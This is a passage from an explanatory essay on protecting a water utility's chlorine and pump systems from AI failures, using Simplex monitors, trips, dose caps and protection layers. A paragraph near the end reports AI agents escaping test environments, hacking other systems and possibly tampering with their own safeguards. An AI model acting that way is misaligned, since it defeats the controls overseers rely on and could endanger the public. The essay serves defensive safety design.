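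**Engineering the event out.** The last phase separates *protections*, which make it impossible to cause the event by digital means, from *mitigations*, which help people detect it, respond to it or recover from it. Suppose a computer controls the pump that fills a storage tank, and an overflow would be a disaster. A separate float switch that cuts power to the pump when the tank is full is a protection, because no command from the computer can override it. Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, rank remedies in an order borrowed from workplace safety. The best remedy is to remove the digital function, though this is rarely possible. The next best is to replace it with something less dangerous, followed by adding a physical control and, last, writing a procedure. They warn that the physical control must not depend on a digital mechanism.

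There is little published evidence that this method prevents disasters. Oberhaus reports more than 35 training and security engagements with utilities and military sites, and calls the first trial, at Florida Power and Light, a success, but gives no figures on harm avoided. Even if none of the 35 has had a catastrophe since, we could conclude from the 3/n rule only that the chance of one is below about 1 in 12 per organisation, which is weak evidence because catastrophes were already rare. The case for the method rests mainly on engineering logic, such as the fact that a pump without power cannot overfill a tank.

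### From an intruder to a bad command

To use the method for AI failures, planners can assume that the AI will issue the worst command it can, at the worst time, instead of assuming that an attacker will get in. The laboratory has already moved some way in this direction. Wright, Lampe and Rawson (2025), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook*, ask teams to list the worst events first and then consider how an attack or a digital failure could cause them. PERA's *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* makes the general point that once a bad output reaches the controls of a hazardous plant, how far it can push the process and what can stop it matter far more than whether it came from the AI or an intruder.

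Tracing routes is much shorter here because the utility gave the AI its access on purpose, so the team doesn't have to work out how someone might steal a password. It needs to list the model's outputs and the equipment each one can move. The list should include missing or late commands, as well as advice to staff, since an operator who trusts the model may carry out a bad suggestion by hand. If the AI can log in to other systems by itself, the team also has to trace routes through those, much as it would for an intruder.

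Much of the laboratory's analysis of corrupted controls also applies to AI failures. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) describes three places where an attacker can interfere with an automated control loop: the readings going in, the rule that turns readings into commands, and the commands coming out. Faults in the same three places, such as a frozen sensor, the tannery shortcut and a wrong dose, do the same damage without an attacker.

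A saboteur has to prepare, perhaps by collecting manuals or buying a copy of the controller to practise on, and the original method watches for such activity. These early warnings don't apply to a model that drifts, because it makes no preparations. Mitigations that depend on spotting an enemy are therefore less useful against AI failures, but a float switch is as useful as before.

The new assumption is deliberately too pessimistic. An intruder can choose the worst moment and silence the alarms first, but an ordinary model error would produce that combination only by chance. Peterson (2021), who writes about the security of industrial control systems, makes a similar objection to the original version in *Consequence and INL's CCE*. He argues that defenders can make a successful attack unlikely, though never impossible, and should spend each extra dollar where it reduces risk the most. He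 was also disappointed that so much of the method was conventional security assessment, which can take six to twelve months.

Assuming that the AI will do the most harm it can is plainly wrong as a forecast but useful as a design rule, because the utility has no trustworthy probability to use instead. The AI version also drops a good part of the assessment that Peterson found excessive. A small utility could start with his two-step alternative of naming the high-consequence events and then finding ways to make each one less harmful if it happens.

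### Important services and impact tolerances

British financial regulators start with how disruption affects customers. As Shelby explains, they require firms to identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, the most disruption the firm could tolerate. Firms must show that they can stay within that limit under "severe but plausible" scenarios. A bank might decide that customers can go without card payments for a few hours but not for two days, whatever the cause of the outage.

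For the water utility, the important service is safe water at the tap, and judging by its storage tank, it could tolerate eight hours without production. To catch silent degradation as well, Shelby proposes adding a limit on correctness, fixed in advance, beyond which a degrading model counts as failed. The utility might count the model as failed if chlorine at the outlet stays below 0.5 milligrams per litre for more than 30 minutes (an invented figure). Shelby admits that such monitoring is much harder when a firm rents its model from a supplier who can change it without notice.

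Shelby sorts AI uses by two properties to decide which need the most attention. *Criticality* is how badly the model's failure would damage an important service. *Substitutability* is how easily the firm could carry on without the model. A use is "substitutable" if another model could take over with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the firm could fall back on staff or simple rules, and "irreducible" if nothing could replace it.

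| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan for an exit and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse running without the model |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor, and stop the use from spreading into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

In one of Shelby's hypothetical cases, a firm replaces its rule-based system for checking payments with a learned model. The model is in tier 2 as long as the old rules still work. If the firm scraps them, the model moves to tier 1, although nothing about it has changed. Chlorine dosing would also move to tier 1 when the last operator who could dose by hand retired.

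The matrix measures how much a firm depends on its AI, which is different from how much damage the AI could do. A chlorine model may be easy to replace, but its outputs could still poison the town before anyone replaces it. Shelby's definition of criticality is broad enough to include harmful outputs, but the substitutability axis and most of the treatments deal with losing the model. The utility would need the matrix to plan for operating without the AI, and a ranking of consequences to decide what the AI may control. Shelby also acknowledges that the categories are matters of judgement, with no measured boundaries.

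### Accidents beyond the design basis

Nuclear regulators faced the same problem of unlisted causes long before AI. A plant's *design basis* includes the accidents that its permanent safety systems must withstand, such as a broken cooling pipe or an earthquake of a certain size. Anything worse is beyond the design basis, and planners traditionally prepared less for it because they considered it unlikely. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the grid supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami far higher than the designers had allowed for then disabled most of the backup power, and three reactors melted down.

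A year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare to keep their reactors and spent fuel cool after an extreme external event. The industry's response, known as FLEX, is designed for a plant that has lost alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water. Operators begin with the installed equipment that still works, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators kept at the site. Each plant has at least one more set of this portable equipment than it has reactors. Finally, heavier equipment arrives from depots in Memphis and Phoenix. The Commission made the requirement part of its permanent regulations in 2019.

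FLEX is useful against unlisted failures because its planning starts from a loss of power and cooling, which many different disasters could cause. The water utility could plan the same way for a day when it cannot trust any of its computers. It might keep a trailer with a generator, a pump and a hand-set chlorine doser on high ground away from the plant, with hose fittings that match the pipes.

Portable equipment shortens the event if the crew has time to connect everything, but unlike a float switch, it doesn't prevent it. The utility has eight hours of stored water if production stops, but no such margin if the tank is full of over-chlorinated water.

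### Ranking the water utility's AI uses

Suppose the utility serves 60,000 people and uses AI for chlorine dosing, pump scheduling, leak detection and billing. To rank them, it needs to look at how badly each could hurt people, how fast, how widely and whether anyone could undo the harm. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, an untested framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, records a similar set of properties: severity, reach, duration and reversibility. A ranking for the utility might look like this, with invented entries:

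| Rank and use | People harmed | Speed | Spread | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chlorine dosing | Widespread illness, possibly deaths | Hours | Whole town | No |
| 2. Pump scheduling | Burst mains; no water for the hospital or fire hydrants | Seconds for a burst, eight hours to empty the tank | A district or the whole town | Pipes yes, fire deaths no |
| 3. Billing that can shut off water | Homes without water, including those of sick people | Minutes | Every home with a remote valve | Mostly |
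| 4. Leak detection | Few directly; at worst a road collapses | Weeks | A few streets | Mostly |
| 5. Billing that only sends bills | Nobody physically; customers lose money | Next bill | All customers | Yes, by refund |

Billing appears twice because the danger depends on what the software can operate. Planners could easily overlook this if they ranked billing by its name, which would put it at the bottom. In December 2022, criminals attacked the Colombian utility Empresas Públicas de Medellín and mainly hit its office and billing systems. According to Water Online (2023), the attack also cut off water to 28,000 customers on prepaid plans.

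Srivastava adds a sensible rule that a use keeps its rating even after someone installs a safeguard. Otherwise the utility might protect its pumps, rate pump scheduling as harmless, and later remove the protection because of that rating. Srivastava also distinguishes failure from harm. A billing model can work as intended and still cut off a family during a heatwave.

Once the ranking is done, some protections are cheap. Wright, Bochman and Ohrt (2023), in *A National Secure-by-Design Strategy*, imagine a utility that wants to control a remote pumping station through a cloud service. The worst thing an intruder could do is switch the pumps on and off too quickly. A $50 analogue relay that enforces a delay between starts prevents the damage. It would also protect the pumps from a scheduling model that switched them too often because it had learned to follow minute-by-minute electricity prices.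 To guard against excessive pressure, training slides from the American Public Works Association suggest a wired pressure switch downstream of each pump. Neither device helps if the model leaves the pumps off, so the utility would also need a level switch that starts a pump when the tank runs low.

### A dosing pump too small to do harm

The top-ranked use allows an even simpler protection. WaterWorld's *Cybersecurity for small water systems* gives the example of a pipe that carries lye, a caustic chemical, into a town's water. If the pipe can deliver at most twice the normal amount, a command to multiply the dose by a hundred will fail. The utility could limit its chlorine dose in the same way by replacing its large valve with a small dosing pump.

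The dose depends on three quantities:

dose = pumping rate × strength of the solution ÷ flow of water

Suppose a million litres of water pass through the plant each hour, and each litre of solution contains 100,000 milligrams of chlorine. On an ordinary day the water uses up 1 milligram per litre and the utility wants 1 milligram left over, so it needs a dose of 2, or 20 litres of solution an hour. After a storm it may need 3.5. The existing valve can pass 400 litres an hour when fully open, for a dose of 40 milligrams per litre. A pump that can manage only 40 litres an hour gives at most

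40 × 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 4 milligrams per litre

That is below the World Health Organization's guideline value of 5 milligrams per litre for chlorine in drinking water. At this flow and strength, the pump cannot deliver a harmful overdose, whether the command comes from a learned shortcut, a frozen sensor, a hacker or an operator's typing mistake, so nobody had to think of the tannery in advance.

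The other two quantities in the formula need limits too. If the flow falls by half, the same pump delivers 8 milligrams per litre, and the AI that schedules the water pumps could cause that drop. The utility could wire in a switch that closes the plant when the flow drops below 800,000 litres an hour, the point at which the maximum dose reaches 5 milligrams per litre. A delivery of double-strength solution would also double the dose, so someone has to test each delivery before it goes into the tank.

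A small pump also does not prevent underdosing. The utility could add another pump, outside the AI's control, that always supplies 15 litres an hour, and shrink the AI's pump to 25. While the fixed pump was running, the dose at normal flow could not fall below 1.5 milligrams per litre. On an ordinary day that would leave 0.5 in the water, which is less than the utility wants but better than none. After a storm, when the water uses up 2.5, it would leave nothing. Physical limits work well against overdoses because the maximum safe dose is fixed, but they work less well against underdoses because the minimum safe dose changes with the condition of the river.

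### What a ranking can miss

Rankings favour sudden events because they are easier to imagine. Suppose a chlorine overdose makes 50 people ill before an alarm stops it, while a slight chlorine shortage makes three people ill each week and goes unnoticed for 26 weeks, harming 78 in total. The by-products of heavy chlorination, which matter only after years of exposure, might be left out of the ranking entirely. The best correction is to score the total harm up to the time when somebody would realistically notice, instead of the harm in the first day. This requires guessing how long a failure could stay hidden.

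Ranking AI uses one by one can also miss harm from combinations. A leak detector that misses cracks wastes water, and a scheduling model that lets the pressure fall annoys customers. If both happen at once, dirty groundwater can seep through the cracks into water that has already been treated. Four AI uses make six pairs, which a team could discuss in an afternoon, but twenty uses make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Working backwards from the outcome is more manageable. A team that starts with "contaminated water in the mains" and asks how it could happen has a fair chance of finding both low pressure and cracks, whichever software is responsible.

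Severity is uncertain too. Freeman and colleagues expect team members to give different scores, and advise them to discuss the outliers and record their reasons. Small disagreements can change the result. If the team in the turbine example had rated the number of affected systems "high" instead of "medium", the total would have risen from 54% to 63%, crossing a 60% cut-off. Planners can reduce this problem by recording a range and acting on the upper end whenever protection is cheap. But an outcome that nobody imagined gets no score, so the list of outcomes has its own U. It is probably much smaller than the U for causes, at least in a plant with only a few dangerous substances and machines.

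The hardest objection is that many small failures may do more harm than one large one. Suppose a severe overdose would make 1,000 people ill and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is one illness a year. If minor dosing errors make one person ill every month, they cause twelve times as much harm, and a utility that plans only for catastrophes will neglect them.

But the estimate of twelve illnesses a year is more reliable than the 1 in 1,000 chance of an overdose. The first comes from experience, and the utility can watch the number fall as it improves the model. The second is close to a guess, since confirming it would take about 3,000 years without an overdose. If the true chance is 1 in 50, the expected harm from an overdose is 20 illnesses a year, which is more than the twelve. A thousand illnesses at once would also overwhelm the hospital, and the yearly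 average doesn't reflect that.

Peterson's rule about the next dollar is a reasonable way to divide the budget. The small dosing pump costs little and removes most of the overdose risk, however large that risk was, so the utility should buy it first. After that, spending more to prevent overdoses would achieve very little, and the money should go to preventing the minor errors that make someone ill every month.

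## Limiting what an AI can do with independent, simpler safeguards

The small dosing pump prevents an overdose no matter what goes wrong inside the model. Other safeguards work the same way, because they check only what a command would do to the equipment, not how the controller arrived at it.

Engineers already use such safeguards around people, whom nobody can verify either. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how one saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He fainted in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Onboard software detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet up. The software needed no information about the pilot, and it would have done the same if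 an AI had been flying.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for such a safeguard is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a thesis that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) explains that it combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is provably correct. A small verified program prevents the fast one from adding, deleting or changing items while it rearranges the list, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program runs late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even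 if a person replaces the fast program and sorts by hand.

With a physical process, it is often impossible to check whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. If it might not, the system rejects the command, and otherwise it gives the command the benefit of the doubt. The design has four parts, shown here for the AI that schedules the water plant's pumps:

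| Part | Job | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | Runs the process well, but nobody can verify it | The AI, which pumps when electricity is cheap |
| Safe controller | Runs the process adequately and is simple enough to verify | A rule that starts the pumps and runs them at full output |
| Monitor | Measures the state of the process and predicts the effect of the next command | A level gauge in the storage tank and a few lines of code |
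| Switching rule | Decides which controller's command reaches the equipment | Start the pumps if the tank falls to a set level |

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses rules from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary controller can handle.

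### Why the AI then cannot cause the hazard

The hard part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within a smaller set of states, from which it can still stop. If the car is at distance d from the wall and can brake at a rate a, its speed v must satisfy

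v² ≤ 2ad

A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared can stop before a wall 25 metres away only if it is going no faster than 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour.

Call the smaller set S, the permitted states. The design needs three conditions:

1. The system starts in S, and no state in S is hazardous.
2. From every state in S, the safe controller can keep the system in S at the next step.
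3. The monitor passes the AI's command only if the next state is certain to be in S. Otherwise the safe controller's command goes through.

Mathematicians call a set that satisfies condition 2 *invariant*. To prove that the AI cannot cause the hazard, suppose the system is in S now. If the monitor passes the AI's command, the next state is in S by condition 3. If the monitor rejects it, the safe controller acts, and the next state is in S by condition 2. The system started in S, so it stays in S after every step. Since no state in S is hazardous, the hazard never occurs.

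The proof holds whatever the AI outputs, even random numbers or the worst possible command every time. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers also don't need to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. That would help the utility a great deal, since its supplier may replace the model overnight.

For the pumps, the hazard is an empty storage tank. Suppose (with invented figures) that the town never uses more than 25,000 litres a minute, that the pumps can supply this much at full output, and that a stopped plant needs an hour to start delivering water. If the pumps are off and 500,000 litres remain, the tank could be empty in 20 minutes, which is 40 minutes before the pumps can help. The permitted states are therefore those in which

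litres in the tank ≥ 25,000 × minutes until the pumps can deliver

This set is invariant because the tank loses at most 25,000 litres during each minute of start-up, while the reserve it needs also shrinks by 25,000 litres. Once the pumps are delivering, the level stops falling. Before letting the AI leave the pumps off for another minute, the monitor must check that the tank holds enough for 61 minutes, or 1,525,000 litres.

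The monitor also takes time. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, show that a monitor of their type should look ahead by the time the fail-safe needs plus two checking intervals, provided each calculation takes less than one interval. With a check every minute, the utility would allow 62 minutes and set its level switch at 1,550,000 litres.

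### What the proof takes for granted

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the plant, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the real plant differs significantly from the model. A burst main could drain the tank faster than 25,000 litres a minute, the level gauge could stick, or the pumps might not start. The utility can add a margin for some of these problems, but only if it anticipates them. The unlisted risk U has therefore shrunk from unforeseen failures in the AI to those in a tank, a gauge and some pumps, which engineers understand much better.

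Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software, and that the simple software runs on time and keeps working despite every fault the design is meant to withstand. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) separate the two on a single chip with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs the neural network, and another handles the sensors, motors, monitor and safe controller. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

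For the pendulum, the engineers could calculate which states the safe controller could recover from. The rover's surroundings were too varied for that, so they set limits on variables such as its speed and distance from obstacles. These limits are sensible, but they depend more on the engineers' judgement than the pendulum's limits do.

Handing control back to the AI also needs care, because Nesti and colleagues note that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. At the water plant, the AI might switch the pumps off as soon as the tank rose above 1,550,000 litres, and the safe controller would switch them back on a minute later. The utility could avoid this by keeping the AI disconnected until the tank reached 3 million litres.

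### Synergistic Simplex

A safe controller that intervenes too often can make the whole system useless. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to solve this problem for driverless cars. Sha is one of the team. They start from their older design, Perception Simplex, in which conventional software searches lidar data for obstacles that the car's neural network has missed. Engineers can prove that this software will detect an obstacle if

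height ≥ k × distance + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this they calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. When the neural network misses a dangerous obstacle, the software brakes to a full stop. Unfortunately, it has no information about lanes, so it sometimes stops for objects that are not in the way.

In the new design, the safety software can send the obstacle's position to the driving software and request a new plan, and it brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. It also uses the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are to decide how to respond. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away.

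Safety standards normally forbid a safeguard from using unverified information from the AI it guards. Bansal and colleagues argue that the AI's lane information is acceptable because lane detection neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. If obstacle detection alone fails, the car is as safe as it was under the older design. By the same reasoning, the safeguard must not use anything that feeds into obstacle detection, because a single fault could then affect both.

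Synergistic Simplex, the newer design, is worse than Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. As an illustration, if each fault had an even chance of spreading along each path open to it, a double failure would lead to a dangerous action 50% of the time with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no safeguard. Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design guarantees safety in this case, since a car with the wrong lane boundaries is in danger anyway. But in their test, one neural network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so a double failure may not be very rare.

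They tested the lane-sharing half of the design in a driving simulator. To imitate the AI missing an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with a harmless obstacle in the next lane.

| Design | Collision rate, obstacle in the car's lane | Share of routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
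|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Perception Simplex | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence on their own, since a car that crashed in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6% chance of the same result, so the case for safety depends mainly on the proof. The improvement from one completed route to seven is more informative, because chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The protected cars that finished took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the neural network alone.

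None of the protected cars finished the route when the obstacle was in their own lane, because each run ended once the car stopped. The team tested replanning separately in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both halves of the design in the same car.

The guarantee assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles are stationary, so it does not cover a child running into the road. According to Bansal and colleagues, it also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, which makes it useful on motorways with a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

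### Cut-offs, caps, permissions and staged release

Many machines need only part of this apparatus. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes two common devices. A *trip* detects that a process has left its safe limits and returns the process to a safe state. A person normally has to reset the trip afterwards. An *interlock* prevents a dangerous action and releases automatically once the action is safe. The utility could fit a trip that shuts off the chlorine when the outlet reading passes 3 milligrams per litre, and an interlock that keeps the chlorine valve closed unless water is flowing. Hard-wiring these devices would keep the AI's software from interfering with them.

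A cap on the size of a command replaces any value outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed one. For the chlorine dose, in milligrams per litre, the rule might be

dose at the valve = max(1.5, min(4, dose from the AI))

so that 40 becomes 4 and zero becomes 1.5. This gives the same range as the two small pumps in the previous section, although a line of code is easier to change by mistake than a pump.

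A cap on the rate of change gives people and other safeguards time to react. If the dose can move by only 0.05 milligrams per litre each minute, it takes 40 minutes to climb from 2 to 4. But raising the dose from 2 to 3.5, a correct response to a storm, would take half an hour, and the water could be short of chlorine in the meantime. Since a dose of 4 is harmless at normal flow, the utility could let the dose rise quickly and limit only how fast it falls. Neither cap would catch the silent degradation caused by the new farmland upstream, because the dose would stay within its range and barely move.

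**Permissions.** The dosing model only needs to read some sensors and write one number, so the utility should make it impossible for the model to change alarm settings or log in to the billing system. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating language models that advise plant operators, defines three levels of authority. A model can be limited to giving advice, allowed to propose corrective actions for a person to approve, or allowed to propose actions within a fixed operating range. Its authority can shrink when the evidence gets worse, but a claim in the model's output that it needs more authority is not grounds for expanding it.

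A water supplier with twenty plants could release a new version in stages, running it for a month with its output disconnected, then using it at one plant, and only later installing it at the other nineteen. A fault that appears within weeks would then affect one town instead of twenty. Staging wouldn't help with faults that take longer to appear. If the supplier began in June with a version that does badly in cold water, all twenty plants might be using it by winter.

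### How much credit an unproven controller gets

Process engineers faced a similar problem when computers began to run chemical plants. Brazendale (1995) warned that computer-based systems can fail in very many complex ways, not all of them predictable, so they cannot be fully tested. The industry responded by limiting the reliability that a safety analysis may assume for an ordinary control system, known as the system's *credit*.

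IEC 61511, the main standard for safety systems in process plants, limits how reliable an owner can claim an ordinary control system is. The lowest rate the owner can claim is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, according to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, an engineering consultancy. An owner who claims a lower rate has to treat the controller as a safety system and meet the extra requirements. HSE uses the same figure. The standard also limits the credit for an ordinary control system used as a safeguard against some other failure. According to Kenexis, it can reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most, so the analysis has to assume that it fails at least one time in ten.

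These rules stop an analyst from making a plant look safe on paper by assuming a nearly perfect controller. They don't show that a given AI has a failure rate as low as the floor. By the 3/n rule, the utility would need 300,000 hours (34 years at one plant) without a dangerous failure to show that its model fails less than once in 100,000 hours.

Guidance written specifically for AI is newer and looser. Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, in January 2024. The final draft from 2023 notes that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It sorts uses of AI by their role:

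| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Works inside a safety function |
| B | Helps engineers to develop a safety function |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two |

If the chlorine supply had a separate trip, the dosing model would be at level C. The model would not be part of the trip, but its mistakes would determine how often the trip had to act.

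*Functional safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) summarises the designs the guidance offers. Engineers can add a backup that uses no AI, or a supervisor that keeps the AI within a safe range of actions. If they know of no backup and no safe limits, they need to use several AI models and combine their outputs or put them to a vote. This last option is less reassuring because all the models might make the same mistake.

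ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, that will contain requirements as well as guidance. According to the scope in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, it will cover conventional safety functions that guard AI systems. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

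### Two layers around the chlorine valve

Suppose the utility cannot switch to small dosing pumps because it needs strong doses to disinfect the plant after repairs. The large valve stays, and a bad command could send 40 milligrams of chlorine per litre to the town. If the AI gets the most credit that the standard allows an ordinary controller, the expected number of dangerous commands is

10⁻⁵ per hour × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.088 per year

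or about one every eleven years. That is far too many for an event that could poison a town.

The utility therefore adds two *protection layers*, safeguards that can each prevent the harm even when everything before them has failed. One is the trip that acts on the outlet reading. The other is a mechanical switch that cuts off the supply when more than 40 litres of solution an hour flow through the chlorine pipe. Staff can bypass the switch with a key during disinfection, when no water goes to the town. Suppose each layer fails once in every 100 occasions on which it has to act. If the failures are independent, the expected number of overdoses is

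0.088 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000009 per year

That is about nine in a million per year, or one overdose in about 114,000 years. A shared power supply or any other link between the layers could make the true rate much higher.

Now suppose the AI issues one dangerous command a day. With the same two layers, the result is

365 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.037 per year

or one overdose every 27 years. The safeguards are just as good as before, but the town is over 4,000 times less safe. The table gives the expected number of overdoses per year for several rates:

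| Dangerous commands from the AI | No layers | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ an hour | 0.088 | 0.00088 | 0.0000088 |
| One a month | 12 | 0.12 | 0.0012 |
| One a day | 365 | 3.65 | 0.0365 |

The estimates in the lower rows are rough, because HSE measures a safeguard by its failures per demand only if it has to act no more than once a year. For safeguards that act more often, it uses failures per hour. If a trip acts every day, each activation also tests it, so the staff might discover a broken one quickly. But daily shutdowns wear out the valve and tempt people to disable the trip.

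Safeguards therefore work well only if the AI is already fairly reliable. Hobbs and colleagues similarly say that runtime assurance is meant to add to confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it. The calculation also suggests that if the utility will accept one overdose in 100,000 years, then with two layers it can tolerate one dangerous command from the AI every ten years. Thirty plant-years without a dangerous command would show with 95% confidence that the AI meets this limit, and a supplier with twenty similar plants could collect them in eighteen months. Without the layers, demonstrating the same overdose target would take 300,000 plant-years.

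Safeguards are worth combining with testing because they leave the AI a much lower reliability target, which testing can demonstrate. They also help to collect the evidence. HSE advises that a protection system should indicate when it has acted, so a utility that followed this advice would find out within the first week if its model issued a dangerous command every day.

### Hazards that a simple monitor cannot catch

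Sha gives the example of a pump that delivers painkillers after surgery when the patient presses a button. Too much could be lethal, and nobody can verify how the patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe however often they press. An hourly limit makes it safe for an ordinary patient, but not if the bag contains the wrong drug, because the pump measures only volume.

A monitor can prevent a hazard only if engineers can describe the hazard in terms of something they can measure in time. If the utility at the water plant relies on laboratory samples that take a week to show chlorine by-products, a trip cannot respond in time. The utility can lower the dose cap after a bad result, but people will already have drunk the water.

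Two AI systems can also create a hazard together when each stays within its limits. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, give an example from telephone networks, where one controller may use more resources to carry more traffic while another cuts resources to save energy. Each decision is reasonable, but together they can degrade the service.

At the water plant, disinfection depends on the chlorine concentration multiplied by its contact time with the water. Suppose the product must be at least 20, in milligrams per litre times minutes (invented figures again). The dosing model may lower the concentration to 0.5, which is enough with the usual hour of contact, since 0.5 × 60 = 30. The pump scheduler may cut the contact time to 25 minutes, which is enough at the usual concentration of 1. If both reach their limits together, the product is only 12.5, and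 neither model's monitor would raise an alarm. A monitor that calculated the product would catch the problem, but someone has to realise that the utility needs one.

A safeguard can also cause an accident. If the chlorine analyser wrongly reads high, the trip shuts off the chlorine and the plant sends out untreated water, unless something stops the water too. False sensor readings likewise triggered MCAS in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

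Language models are harder to monitor because they can produce any text and, when they act as agents, can also run programs and operate other software. Misra and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly diagnoses a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor. Its advice may still break a procedure, rely on a suspect flow reading, exceed the model's authority or come too late, and no single limit on a valve covers all of these problems.

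ADMITBench puts each proposed action through a series of checks on its evidence, authority, procedure and physical consequences. An action that fails any check is ineligible, however good it is otherwise. A model can pass by recommending that the operators wait, verify a reading or call someone more senior. The framework evaluates models offline and does not block actions in a working plant. Its first release covers a reactor and a distillation column. People write the rules for each plant, so a hazard they overlook will also be missing from the checks.

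*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping large general-purpose models away from direct control. The models would help interpret the surroundings and suggest plans, while a Simplex layer with a verified controller would guard the machine. The paper is a research agenda, and it lists writing adequate specifications among the unsolved problems.

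An agent with access to a computer might also tamper with the safeguard itself, which would break Sha's requirement that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters (December 2026). Software permissions are therefore weaker protection against such an agent than against the dosing model, which can only output a number. If the utility lets an agent near its controls, it should rely mainly on devices with no network connection, such as the float switch on the tank and the relay on the pumps.

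## Preparing organisations to absorb and recover from surprises

A safeguard can act only on something that engineers thought to measure. If a hazard gets past every safeguard at the water plant, the outcome depends on the staff and whether they have the time, equipment and authority to improvise. The field of *resilience engineering* studies how organisations manage this. Its supporters regard surprises as normal and want organisations to invest in coping with them as well as predicting them.

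### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic argument for this approach. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he objected to the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that possible disasters are endless compared with those that have happened, so a society that tried to guard against all of them would use up the resources it needed to respond to the one it missed. He preferred to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous disasters and deal with the rest as they came. But he also wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overload the people who have to respond.

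His 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, developed the argument into a general theory. According to a review by the sociologist James Short, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger and also know what to do about it. If either is missing, he favoured more resilience and less anticipation, because preventive measures might do more harm than good. For the water plant, the rule might work out like this (with invented examples):

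| | The utility knows what to do | The utility does not know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | The chlorine valve will stick sooner or later. Anticipate: fit a second shut-off valve | The model will become less accurate as the river changes, but nobody knows what retraining it will need. Mostly resilience |
| Unpredictable | A lorry spills chemicals upstream. Mostly resilience: be ready to close the intake and use the tank | The AI fails in a way that nobody has imagined. Resilience |

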